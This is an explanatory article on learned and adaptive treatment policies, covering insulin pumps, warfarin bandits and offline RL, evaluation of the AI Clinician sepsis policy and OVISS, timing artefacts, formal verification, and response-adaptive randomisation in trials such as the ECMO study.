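These two speeds of adaptation matter when a user's response to insulin changes. If someone starts a steroid, the pump reacts to rising glucose within minutes, but only up to its cap, and the estimate of daily need takes days to rise. When the steroid stops, the estimate will be too high for several days. Until it falls, avoiding hypoglycaemia depends largely on the pump cutting off insulin in time.

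Manufacturers first tested most of these pumps in people with type 1 diabetes, but later trials included other patients. In 2025 Kudva and colleagues reported a 13-week trial in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes. Time in the target glucose range rose from 48% to 64% with an automated pump, and from 51% to 52% in people who continued their usual insulin treatment. An earlier trial by Bally and colleagues (2018) tested automated delivery in patients with type 2 diabetes on general hospital wards. Patients on automated delivery spent 66% of the time between 100 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 42% for patients on ordinary injections, and had no more hypoglycaemia. This is better evidence of transfer than the iNCDSS trial provides, because general wards treat many patients that endocrinology wards do not. However, the control group received ordinary ward care, which is a weaker comparison than the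 three senior endocrinologists in the iNCDSS trial.

ADA Meeting News describes the AIDING trial, a more demanding comparison in American hospitals. The trial enrolled adults outside intensive care whose glucose was hard to manage, and compared an automated insulin pump with several injections a day plus a continuous glucose monitor. Because both groups wore sensors, any difference should come mainly from the pump.

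Data from everyday use cover far more people but are harder to interpret. Breton and Kovatchev reported in 2021 that time in range rose from 64% to 74% among 9,451 users of another system, Control-IQ, and stayed there for a year. They counted only people who had used the system for the full year, so anyone who gave it up after repeated low blood sugar was missing from the results. Ying and colleagues note that cost, complexity and patients' reluctance limit who uses such pumps, so current users may not resemble the people who would receive them if they became standard treatment.

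### Learning warfarin doses one patient at a time

All the insulin systems had a dosing rule, either learned or written by people, before they treated anyone. In 2020, Hamsa Bastani and Mohsen Bayati published a warfarin policy that is designed to learn its rule while treating patients. It is a contextual bandit, meaning a bandit that takes each patient's characteristics into account.

They tried it on records of about 5,500 patients whose correct dose was already known. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* gives the three choices as low (under 21 mg a week), medium (21 to 49 mg) and high (over 49 mg). For each patient, the bandit works as follows:

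1. It reads 93 characteristics, including age, diagnoses and genetic variants.
2. If the patient's place in the queue falls in a "forced" round, it gives the dose scheduled for that place, whatever the characteristics.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the result of each dose from formulas fitted to earlier patients. A statistical method called the lasso sets most of the weights in these formulas to zero, because only a few characteristics matter much.
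4. It discards doses that look clearly worse according to the forced patients alone, then picks the best remaining dose using everyone's results.
5. It scores 0 if the dose was correct and −1 if it was not, and updates the formula for that dose.

The forced rounds are necessary because the bandit receives outcome data only for the dose it gives. Without them, if the first few patients on the high dose happened to do badly, the bandit might never try that dose again and never learn which patients need it.

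Gathering this information puts early patients at risk. *Provably Efficient High-Dimensional Bandit Learning with Batched Feedbacks* (2023) ran the bandit with five forced patients per dose in each round. Under Bastani and Bayati's schedule, this setting forces the dose for all of the first 30 patients and for 45 of the first 60. The schedule ignores patients' characteristics, so on average only a third of forced patients would get the right dose, whatever the mix of patients. A frail patient who needs 15 mg a week could receive more than 49 mg. A third of the 135 forced doses would go to the first 60 patients, so the average harm over all 5,528 patients looks small even though the early patients face much more risk.

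*Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) found that the bandit needed about 90 patients before it made better choices than physicians, while a similar bandit without the lasso needed about 220. The first 90 patients would on average have been better off with a doctor, and what the bandit learned from them would benefit others. Conservative bandits can limit the total loss, but they still have to try each dose on a first patient.

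Learning was easier in the experiment than it would be in a clinic. The bandit received immediate feedback on whether each dose was right, whereas finding a patient's stable dose takes weeks. The delay may not be a serious obstacle, since a version that updated its formulas only 50 times over the whole sequence did nearly as well. The scoring is a bigger problem for safety. If a patient needs 20 mg, the medium and high doses each count as one error, although the high dose is far more likely to cause bleeding.

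This bandit would also be slow to test every dose on a new population, because the gaps between its forced rounds keep doubling. With five forced patients per dose, it would force no doses from the 1,921st patient through the 3,825th. If a new group of patients arrived after the 2,000th, the bandit would keep discarding doses based on 120 forced patients from the old population. It could rule out the correct dose for the new patients without trying it on them. More data would not help if the record omitted the characteristic that mattered, as with the genetic variants missing from COAG.

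### Learning warfarin doses from old trials

Offline RL avoids experimenting on new patients. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained on data from 22,502 patients in three completed drug trials and tested on the records of 5,730 patients from a fourth. All had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. At each visit, the policy chooses one of seven changes to the weekly dose, from a cut of more than 20% to an increase of more than 20%.

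Visits were irregular, so Petch and colleagues drew a straight line between successive INR results and gave one point for each day on which the line lay between 2 and 3. One neural network learned to estimate the total future points that would follow each dose change. A second learned which changes clinicians had made in similar patients, and the policy could choose only from those.

The policy was tested by comparing 903 clinics. Where clinicians' doses were 10% closer to the policy's, patients spent 6.8 percentage points more time in the target INR range and had 11% fewer strokes, clots and major bleeds. This might reflect better care at those clinics. If so, patients there who were taking dabigatran, a blood thinner that does not need INR-guided dosing, should have benefited too. Their event rate was only 4% lower, which could be due to chance. That makes better care a less likely explanation,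 but the clinics might also have had more patients whose INR was stable. When a patient's INR stays in range, the clinician and the policy will usually both leave the dose alone, so clinics with many such patients will show both high agreement and good control.

Petch and colleagues also tested a simple published rule in the same way. It raises the dose by 15% if the INR is below 1.5 and by 10% if it is between 1.5 and 2, leaves it unchanged from 2 to 3, and makes similar cuts above 3. Agreement with this rule predicted 6.1 points more time in range and 10% fewer events, almost as good as the neural network. The rule also makes smaller dose changes. For a patient on 35 mg a week with an INR of 1.4, it recommends about 40 mg. In 63% of cases with an INR that low, the learned policy recommended an increase of more than 20%, or over 42 mg for this patient.

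*Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* suggests why learned warfarin policies can be aggressive. If a policy cannot distinguish strong responders from weak ones at the start, it may give everyone a dose high enough for the weak responders, then make large cuts for those whose INR overshoots. In the paper's simulations, a deep RL policy also failed to learn sensible doses for some very high INRs, where a mistake is most dangerous.

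Petch and colleagues found that adding inputs such as age, ethnicity and other drugs made their policy slightly worse on the fourth trial. They suspect that the larger model had learned links between patients' characteristics and INR that held only in the first three trials. A policy with fewer inputs may therefore transfer better if it gets regular INR feedback, since a high INR shows that a patient is sensitive to warfarin even if nobody has tested the responsible gene. This feedback helps only after treatment has begun, and the policy does not choose starting doses.

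It also learned from patients who are becoming less typical of warfarin users. Newer drugs are replacing warfarin for atrial fibrillation, but people with mechanical heart valves still have no other oral option, and all four trials excluded them. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* describes a separate RL policy for Chinese patients after valve replacement. On 1,260 test records, it had an estimated success rate of 80.8%, compared with 41.6% for clinicians. Success meant leaving hospital with an INR between 1.8 and 2.5, without ever exceeding 3. A policy trained to aim for an INR of 2 to 3 could meet that target but miss this one, so a hospital would have to change the reward as well as the training data before using it for these patients.

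Petch and colleagues suggest using their method for other drugs that doctors adjust by repeated measurement, such as the blood thinner heparin and the epilepsy drug phenytoin. They say that even for warfarin, a randomised trial should come before routine use. Such a trial would have to be large to detect a difference in major bleeding. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025, found that only three reported any safety outcome and none had enough patients to detect such a difference.

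## Judging a sepsis policy from past records

Sepsis policies lack the kind of frequent, agreed measure of success that helps researchers judge insulin and warfarin policies. Researchers have had to estimate their effect on survival almost entirely from records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment. Estimating how those patients would have fared under a policy requires strong assumptions, and most arguments about sepsis policies concern those assumptions.

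### How the AI Clinician was built

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, whose hazardous decisions Festor and colleagues later counted. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They built it from about 17,000 patients in the MIMIC-III intensive care database:

1. They cut each patient's record into 4-hour steps and summarised the measurements in each step.
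2. They grouped similar summaries into 750 patient states.
3. They sorted doses of intravenous fluid into five levels and doses of vasopressor into five, which gives 25 combinations.
4. For each state and combination, they counted which states came next and turned the counts into probabilities.
5. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
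6. They calculated the expected reward of a starting policy, switched each state to the treatment with the highest expected reward, and repeated this until no switch helped (a method called policy iteration).

The records provide little data for a model of this size. With about 14 steps per patient, they contain roughly 245,000 decisions spread over 18,750 pairs of state and treatment, an average of 13 per pair. Many pairs have far fewer because doctors mostly choose the same few treatments in a given state.

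A rare treatment can therefore look best by luck. Suppose that 80% of patients in some state survive whatever the treatment. If 15 of them received a particular treatment, the chance that at least 14 survived is about one in six. With five such treatments, the chance that at least one has 14 or more survivors is about 60%. Policy iteration would then select it over the usual treatment, whose 80% survival rate comes from hundreds of patients.

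The researchers tried to prevent this by allowing only treatments that doctors chose fairly often, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, but not in the other 237, so the restriction reduced the problem without removing it.

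They also used the model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own treatment. It predicted that 22.47% would die, compared with 22.5% in the records. This close match tests the model only under the treatment that produced the data, so its predictions could still be wrong for patients whom the AI Clinician would treat differently.

### Estimating results by reweighting records

For the AI Clinician, Komorowski's team used a form of off-policy evaluation called importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done. The weight of one patient's record is:

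w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

At each step t, π is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded treatment a in state s, and π_b is the probability that the doctors would. The symbol Π means that the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together. If G is the patient's total reward and n is the number of patients, there are two ways to average:

ordinary estimate = Σ wG / n

weighted estimate = Σ wG / Σ w

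Suppose there is only one decision. Doctors give a vasopressor to 20% of patients in a certain state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. A patient who received it has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and a patient who did not has a weight of 0. Among 100 patients, 20 would typically have received the drug. If 16 of those survived, the ordinary estimate of survival under the new policy is 5 × 16/100 = 80%.

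By chance, however, 30 patients might have received it, of whom 24 survived. The ordinary estimate is then 5 × 24/100 = 120%, which is impossible. The weighted version divides by the total weight, 5 × 30 = 150, instead of by 100, and gives 80% again. Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted version and acknowledge that it can be biased, although the bias shrinks as records accumulate.

Long treatments cause a more serious problem, because few records match the policy at every step. Suppose a policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, and doctors agree with it on 80% of decisions, independently at each step. Three days of care contain 18 four-hour steps, so the share of records that match the policy throughout is 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%. Of 10,000 patients, about 180 count towards the estimate and the rest have a weight of zero. If severe harm occurs in 2% of patients, those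 180 records will contain about four cases, far too few to test a safety limit.

Even the 180 records may not count equally. Suppose every decision in them was one that doctors made 80% of the time, except for three decisions in a single record that they made only 5% of the time. That record's weight would be (0.8/0.05)³ = 4,096 times any other's, or 96% of the total. The estimated survival rate under the policy would be above 95% if that one patient lived and below 5% if the patient died.

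### Estimating results by fitting a value function

Fitted Q-evaluation can learn from records that agree with the policy only part of the time. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward if a patient in state s receives treatment a and the policy makes every decision after that. The procedure starts by setting Q to zero everywhere. For each recorded step, it then calculates a target:

y = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

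Here r is the reward at that step, s′ is the state that followed, π(s′) is the treatment the policy would choose there, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. A regression model learns to predict y from the state and treatment, and its predictions become the new Q. The calculation repeats until Q converges. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q over patients' first states, using the treatment the policy would choose in each.

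Suppose doctors gave a patient fluid, as the policy would have, and her blood pressure recovered. They then added a vasopressor that the policy would have withheld. Importance sampling discards her record because of the second decision. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the first decision and scores it using the outcomes of similar patients whose blood pressure recovered and who received no vasopressor. If the records contain few such patients, the regression model extrapolates from dissimilar ones, and readers can't tell this from the final figure.

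### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) wrote the most detailed early critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found it odd that, in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski's team had built, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors.

Jeter and colleagues blamed importance sampling. Only about a third of the patients ever received a vasopressor. The records that match a no-drug policy belong to patients who needed no drugs, and most of them survive. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in the same way. If it recommended no treatment for a very sick patient who died despite being treated, the death would count against the doctors, but the record would drop out of the AI Clinician's score.

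Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score was misleading for this reason, but denied that the AI Clinician shared the problem. It recommends more vasopressor on average than doctors give, whereas a policy that owed its score to healthy, untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment. This rules out the extreme version of the objection, but the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's advice could still have been less ill than the rest. Comparing how ill patients were in heavily and lightly weighted records would test this.

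We can roughly check any such estimate by converting it back into a death rate. With rewards of +100 and −100, and ignoring any discount, a value of 55 corresponds to a death rate of 22.5%. If Festor and colleagues used the same rewards, their estimate of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician implies that about one patient in 400 would die, which is implausibly low for sepsis in intensive care.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the policy themselves, using 1-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version advised no treatment. The reply to this is persuasive, because the rebuilt policy came from different patients and a different model, and a single patient proves little. The patient's own doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of about 50 for more than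 ten hours, which suggests they had a reason that wasn't in the record.

The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include credit for restoring blood pressure, because fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within hours but do not cure the infection. Komorowski and colleagues replied that some treatments that improved short-term measurements in trials worsened survival. Both concerns are reasonable, since survival alone is weak evidence about any single decision, and a policy rewarded for raising blood pressure can learn to overtreat.

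The evidence that the policy transfers to other hospitals is also hard to interpret. Komorowski's team tested it on 80,257 patients from a second American database. In MIMIC-III, patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician advised died almost twice as often, but in the second database the shortfall seemed to make no difference. Komorowski and colleagues point out that the MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 patients, with few at the extremes. They add that the graphs used for this comparison averaged each patient's differences from the advised dose, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. The graphs are therefore weak evidence for or against the policy.

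Neither group thought the AI Clinician was ready to treat patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept and called for a prospective trial.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

A later study, OVISS, examined the narrower question of when to add a second drug in septic shock. Doctors usually give the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin. Guidelines recommend adding it when norepinephrine is not enough, but trials have not established at what norepinephrine dose to do so. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a policy that recommended every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They then compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients in three other American databases.

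| Database | Patients | Doctors started vasopressin | Policy advised it | Median norepinephrine dose at the start: doctors | Median dose at the start: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (one Boston hospital) | 3,056 | 49% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU (208 hospitals) | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| UPMC (18 Pennsylvania hospitals) | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All three | 10,217 | 31% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.20 |

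Doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The doctors' use of vasopressin varied more than twofold between databases, while the policy recommended it for nearly every patient.

Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the odds of death in hospital were lower when care matched the policy, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This ratio is for each hour of care, but if it applied to a whole stay, it would reduce a 40% risk of death to about 35%. Weighted importance sampling also gave the policy an advantage of 31 reward points (15 to 52), although the interval for held-out patients from the California hospitals was −48 to 129, which includes zero.

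Doctors' treatment rarely matched the policy exactly. The policy advised vasopressin for 2,362 patients who received it, but only 338 of them received it in the hour the policy chose. If these counts all refer to the three outside databases, about 500 other patients neither received vasopressin nor had it recommended. On that assumption, doctors and the policy agreed throughout in only about 8% of patients, most of whom never received vasopressin. The odds ratio comes from a regression that compares care hour by hour and so can use partial agreement, but the regression relies on other assumptions about why doctors agreed or disagreed with the policy.

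The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by Hrishee Vaidya, raises two concerns about the policy itself. The training method could select treatments that no doctor had given in a particular state, without penalty. The reward also seems arbitrary. It gave one point for each hour survived, subtracted 20 for death, and added points for improvements in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Without the points for improvements, a patient who moved to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scored 24, the same as a patient who died after 44 hours.

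The link with mortality depended on these modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted each part of the reward equally or used 2-hour steps. With a slightly heavier discount on later rewards, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). Some of these versions might miss a real benefit, but a hospital could not rely on a finding that changes with the length of a time step.

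### Why matching the policy could look beneficial

Confounding occurs when something that influences treatment also influences the outcome. Suppose an attentive team drains infected abscesses within hours and also starts vasopressin early, while a busier team delays both. The first team's patients survive more often, so early vasopressin appears to save lives even if only the drainage helped. The OVISS records did not include the source of each patient's infection or when doctors dealt with it.

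Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure by giving extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. To judge the effect of unmeasured differences, they calculated an E-value of 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both treatment and death, each with a risk ratio of 1.46. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, so a fairly modest hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

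The study also included checks that should show no effect if hidden bias is small. As expected, matching the policy did not predict whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours. Starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock was not associated with fewer deaths (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), so any real benefit of the policy must come from choosing the right moment for each patient. Matching the policy was also associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found much smaller effects on the kidneys, so some of this difference is probably due to confounding.

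A small study from a single intensive care unit shows how easily agreement with a rule can appear to save lives. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined a written protocol for starting vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25. Of 155 patients, 98 received care that followed the protocol, and 30.6% of them died, compared with 52.6% of the others. The reported percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 counted as adherent only because they never reached the threshold and never received vasopressin. Those patients were presumably less ill to begin with. After adjustment for recorded severity, non-adherence was still associated with 2.27 times the odds of death, but de Nadal warns that confounding could explain this.

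### What randomised trials can add

Randomisation deals with confounding because chance, not a doctor's judgement, decides who gets which treatment. VASSPR is a randomised trial of early against late vasopressin in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates monthly between two recommendations (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*). One is to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other is to wait until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

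Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, but the investigators do not appear to have published results by early December 2026. The trial may also be too small to settle the question. Peltan and colleagues expected about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. About 30% of patients would never reach the lower threshold, so the recommendation could not affect them. If early vasopressin reduced mortality by five percentage points among the rest, as OVISS might suggest, the overall difference would be about 3.5 points, which the trial could easily miss.

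VASSPR compares two fixed thresholds, so it does not test the OVISS policy. A clear benefit from starting early would support the policy's general advice to start early, but testing the specific times it recommends would require a trial in which the policy guides some patients' care.

The AI Clinician generally advised giving less fluid and giving low doses of vasopressor to more patients. The ARISE FLUIDS trial (2026) tested that general direction by comparing early vasopressors with early fluids, and patients in the vasopressor group did not spend more days alive and out of hospital. Clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that deaths at 28 and 90 days were more common in the vasopressor group, though not significantly so, while fluid on the lungs was more common in the fluid group (5.0% against 0.6%). The trial makes large gains from shifting everyone towards vasopressors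 less plausible, but it could not show whether a policy that picked the right patients for each treatment would help.

### Timing errors that make a policy look better

Like confounding, the AI Clinician's 4-hour steps can make records misleading, because they can change the apparent order of events. Jeter and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood pressure collapses, and who then receives a vasopressor and recovers, all within four hours. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so a policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

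Researchers can avoid using measurements taken after a treatment by pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous step, but this causes a different error. Suppose a patient's glucose is normal all morning but rises sharply at 1 p.m., so a nurse increases the insulin at 1.10 p.m. If the steps run from 8 a.m. to noon and from noon to 4 p.m., it will look as if the nurse was responding to the normal morning readings and the extra insulin caused the high reading.

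In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often this happens in the records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions. (Vaidya also wrote the appraisal of OVISS.) When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same step, dividing the record into steps reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, even with 1-hour steps. Averaging the readings also hid many episodes of low and high glucose.

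Frost and colleagues tested whether this harms patients using 30 simulated people with type 1 diabetes. A trained insulin policy stood in for a competent clinician, making decisions at irregular times. They trained three kinds of offline policy on its records, using either the original timings or steps of 10 minutes, 2 hours or 4 hours. They then let each policy treat the simulated patients.

Every policy trained on 4-hour steps did worse than the stand-in clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation, applied to the same 4-hour records, had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. The policies had learned from a false sequence of events, and the evaluation scored them on that same sequence. With the original timings, the two better offline methods did better than the stand-in clinician, and the predictions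 were fairly accurate.

With the finer 10-minute steps, the predictions were also reasonably accurate, but most of the policies still failed to beat the stand-in clinician. They had learned to choose doses that could be changed every ten minutes, so when the next decision came much later, a dose meant for ten minutes could run for hours.

This experiment concerned diabetes, not sepsis, and the times between decisions were random. Hospital staff check sicker patients more often, which could make the problem better or worse. Frost and colleagues also did not test policies that plan with an explicit model of patients, as the AI Clinician does. Their result does not measure the error in the AI Clinician's score, but it shows that a policy can score well on 4-hour records and still be worse than current care.

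This risk affects most published work. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in health care from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 resampled their data into regular time steps, while only one explicitly modelled irregular times between decisions. Only three studies tested a policy prospectively in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

Doctors' intentions can mislead a policy too. When doctors stop trying to prolong a dying patient's life, they withdraw vasopressors even as the patient's lactate rises. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, warn that policies can copy this pattern and that fitted Q-evaluation does not detect it. They changed measurements in patients' records and observed how the policies' advice changed. One policy recommended less vasopressor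 as lactate rose, contrary to guidelines. A hospital could run this test without waiting for outcomes, but passing it would show only that the advice changes in the direction guidelines suggest.

### Proving something about a sepsis policy

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied formal verification to ICU-Sepsis, a public model of sepsis patients that follows the AI Clinician's design. The model has 716 patient states, the same 25 treatment combinations, and a fixed probability of moving from each state to any other under each treatment. A program called a model checker can calculate exactly, rather than estimate, how likely a patient in this model is to survive under a given policy.

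Gross illustrates the method with a tiny model. A new patient can receive treatment A or B. Under A, 30% survive immediately and 70% move to a second state. Under B, 40% move to the second state and 60% die. From the second state, 80% survive. Survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% under A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% under B. The model checker does the same calculation across hundreds of states, and can also find the best and worst results that any policy could produce.

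In the full model, survival is between 63.3% and 87.5% under any policy. Whatever the treatment, at least 44% of patients will at some point have an organ failure score in the worst quarter, so no policy in this model could meet a safety limit that allowed only 30% of patients to reach such scores.

Gross then trained a neural network that reached the maximum of 87.5%. During training, a shield replaced any treatment that was not among the best for survival. "Safe" therefore meant optimal for survival, and the shield set no separate limit on harm.

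The analysis also found a weakness that was not visible in the survival figure. In 93.4% of states, the most influential input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition. A policy that does this could fail in a hospital where doctors give fluids differently before it takes over.

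The proof applies only to the model, whose probabilities come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Confounding and timing errors in those records carry over into the probabilities, and the model checker cannot detect them. The proof also doesn't cover a population shift. In the tiny example, if survival from the second state fell from 80% to 60% because sicker patients arrived, survival under treatment A would fall from 86% to 72%. A hospital could instead calculate the worst result over a range of probabilities, as in robust training. With a range of 60% to 85% for survival from the second state, the guaranteed survival under treatment A would be 72%.

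## Running a trial that adapts while patients change

A randomised trial avoids most of the confounding that makes past records hard to interpret, but it can last for years, and its patients may change. This does little damage in an ordinary trial, because the proportions of patients assigned to each treatment stay the same throughout. Some trials instead use response-adaptive randomisation (RAR), which changes the proportions as results come in so that more patients get the treatment that seems to be working. The allocation rule is then an adaptive policy, and a population shift can distort its allocations.

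### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the first RAR method in 1933. For a trial that compares survival under two treatments, A and B, Thompson sampling works as follows:

1. Before the trial, treat every survival rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each treatment. (Statisticians call this starting belief a prior, and may choose a different one.)
2. After s survivals and f deaths on a treatment, describe its plausible survival rates by a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. This distribution narrows as results accumulate.
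3. For the next patient, draw one survival rate at random from each treatment's distribution.
4. Give the patient the treatment with the higher draw.

Thompson sampling assigns a patient to treatment A with a probability equal to the current probability that A is better. A treatment that looks worse is still assigned some of the time, so Thompson sampling doesn't need forced rounds as the warfarin bandit does. If 6 of the first 10 patients on A survived and 4 of the first 10 on B, the next patient has an 80% chance of receiving A. However, two equal treatments with 50% survival would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

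Some trials therefore use a more cautious version, which Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a review of the field. If P is the probability that A is better, the patient's chance of receiving A is:

P^c / (P^c + (1 − P)^c)

Setting c to 1 gives Thompson sampling, and setting it to 0 gives a 50/50 split. With c at 1/2, the 80% in the example becomes 67%.

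### A false difference between equal treatments

Suppose A and B are equally good, but mortality falls from 40% in the first period of a trial to 20% in the second because the hospital starts admitting less severely ill patients. Each period has 100 patients. The trial splits them 50/50 between A and B in the first period and, after a lucky run for A, 80/20 in the second. The table shows the expected deaths.

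| | Patients on A | Deaths on A | Patients on B | Deaths on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period one | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Period two | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Both periods | 130 | 36 (27.7%) | 70 | 24 (34.3%) |

Mortality is the same for both treatments within each period, but A's overall mortality is 6.6 percentage points lower because 71% of B's patients came from the period with higher mortality, compared with 38% of A's.

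A small chance difference in deaths can produce such a split. If 18 of the first 50 patients on A and 22 of the first 50 on B died, Thompson sampling would send about 79% of the next patients to A. If the treatments were equally effective, the allocation after 100 patients would be 80/20 or more lopsided, in either direction, roughly 40% of the time.

A larger trial would make the problem worse. With 200 patients, a gap of 6.6 points could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 patients in the same proportions, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.002, and the investigators would probably conclude that A saves lives. The error would also affect allocation, because Thompson sampling, given the pooled results in the table, would put the probability that A is better at about 84% and assign it still more patients.

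If mortality had instead risen from 20% to 40%, the pooled figures would be 32.3% for A and 25.7% for B. An influx of sicker patients can therefore shift a trial's assignments away from a treatment that is as good as the alternative or better.

Changes in care can have the same effect as changes in case mix. For example, *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* describes a new operation whose success rate rises as surgeons learn it. Robertson and colleagues report simulations of 100-patient trials in which the treatments were equally effective and a standard test should have found a difference 5% of the time. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, the false positive rate was almost 15% with the cautious version of Thompson sampling and almost 25% with a rule designed to benefit as many participants as possible. It stayed just above 5% with a rule that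 shifted the allocation only slightly. The cautious version's rate was about 9% even without a trend, so the trend explains only part of its excess false positives.

### Remedies and their costs

**Period adjustment** compares the treatments within each period and then averages the differences. In the example, both differences are zero. The safest periods are the intervals between changes in allocation, because within each one a trend affects both treatments alike. This is a good reason to update the allocation after groups of patients rather than after every patient.

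Assigning patients unequally makes the comparison between treatments less precise. The variance of the comparison is roughly proportional to 1/n_A + 1/n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of patients on each treatment. A period with an 80/20 split needs 56% more patients than one with a 50/50 split for equal precision. With a 90/10 split, it needs 2.8 times as many, as Proschan and Evans (2020) calculate in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*.

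Investigators can also fit a curve to the trend, but this works only if the curve has the right shape. A re-randomisation test avoids that assumption. Investigators keep the patients' outcomes fixed, as if the treatments made no difference, then rerun the allocation rule thousands of times and count how often a gap as large as the observed one appears. The test protects against trends nobody has noticed, but it can miss real differences that a standard test would find.

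Period adjustment accounts for changes in patients' underlying risk, but not for changes in how they respond to treatment. If treatment A reduces deaths in the first population and increases them in the second, the average effect may be close to zero and inaccurate for both groups.

**Block randomisation** keeps the split between treatments fixed, for instance by assigning exactly five of every ten patients to each. In the example, pooled mortality would be 30% for both treatments. However, half the patients continue to get the worse treatment, if there is one, until the trial stops.

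**A protected control share** suits trials that compare several new treatments with usual care. Suppose usual care always gets 40% of patients, while new treatment A's share rises from 30% to 50% and B's falls from 30% to 10%. With the same fall in mortality, overall mortality is 30% on usual care, 27.5% on A and 35% on B. A's false advantage over usual care is 2.5 points, smaller than 6.6 but not zero, so the trial still needs period adjustment. The trial also gives usual care to 80 of its 200 patients even if a new treatment is better. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* suggests a relatively high, fixed control share for trials with several new treatments, and a fixed or tightly restricted allocation for trials with only two arms.

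### The ECMO trial and the argument over RAR

The best-known RAR trial, published in 1985, tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns with severe lung failure. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The investigators expected 80% of babies on standard treatment to die. They assigned treatments by drawing balls from an imaginary urn that started with one ball for each treatment. They added an ECMO ball when a baby survived on ECMO or died on standard treatment, and a standard ball when a baby died on ECMO or survived on standard treatment.

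The first baby received ECMO and survived, and the second received standard treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one standard ball, so the third baby had a 75% chance of ECMO, and by the twelfth the chance was 92%. The third through twelfth babies all received ECMO and survived. The trial ended with 11 babies on ECMO and one, who had been sicker than the others, on standard treatment.

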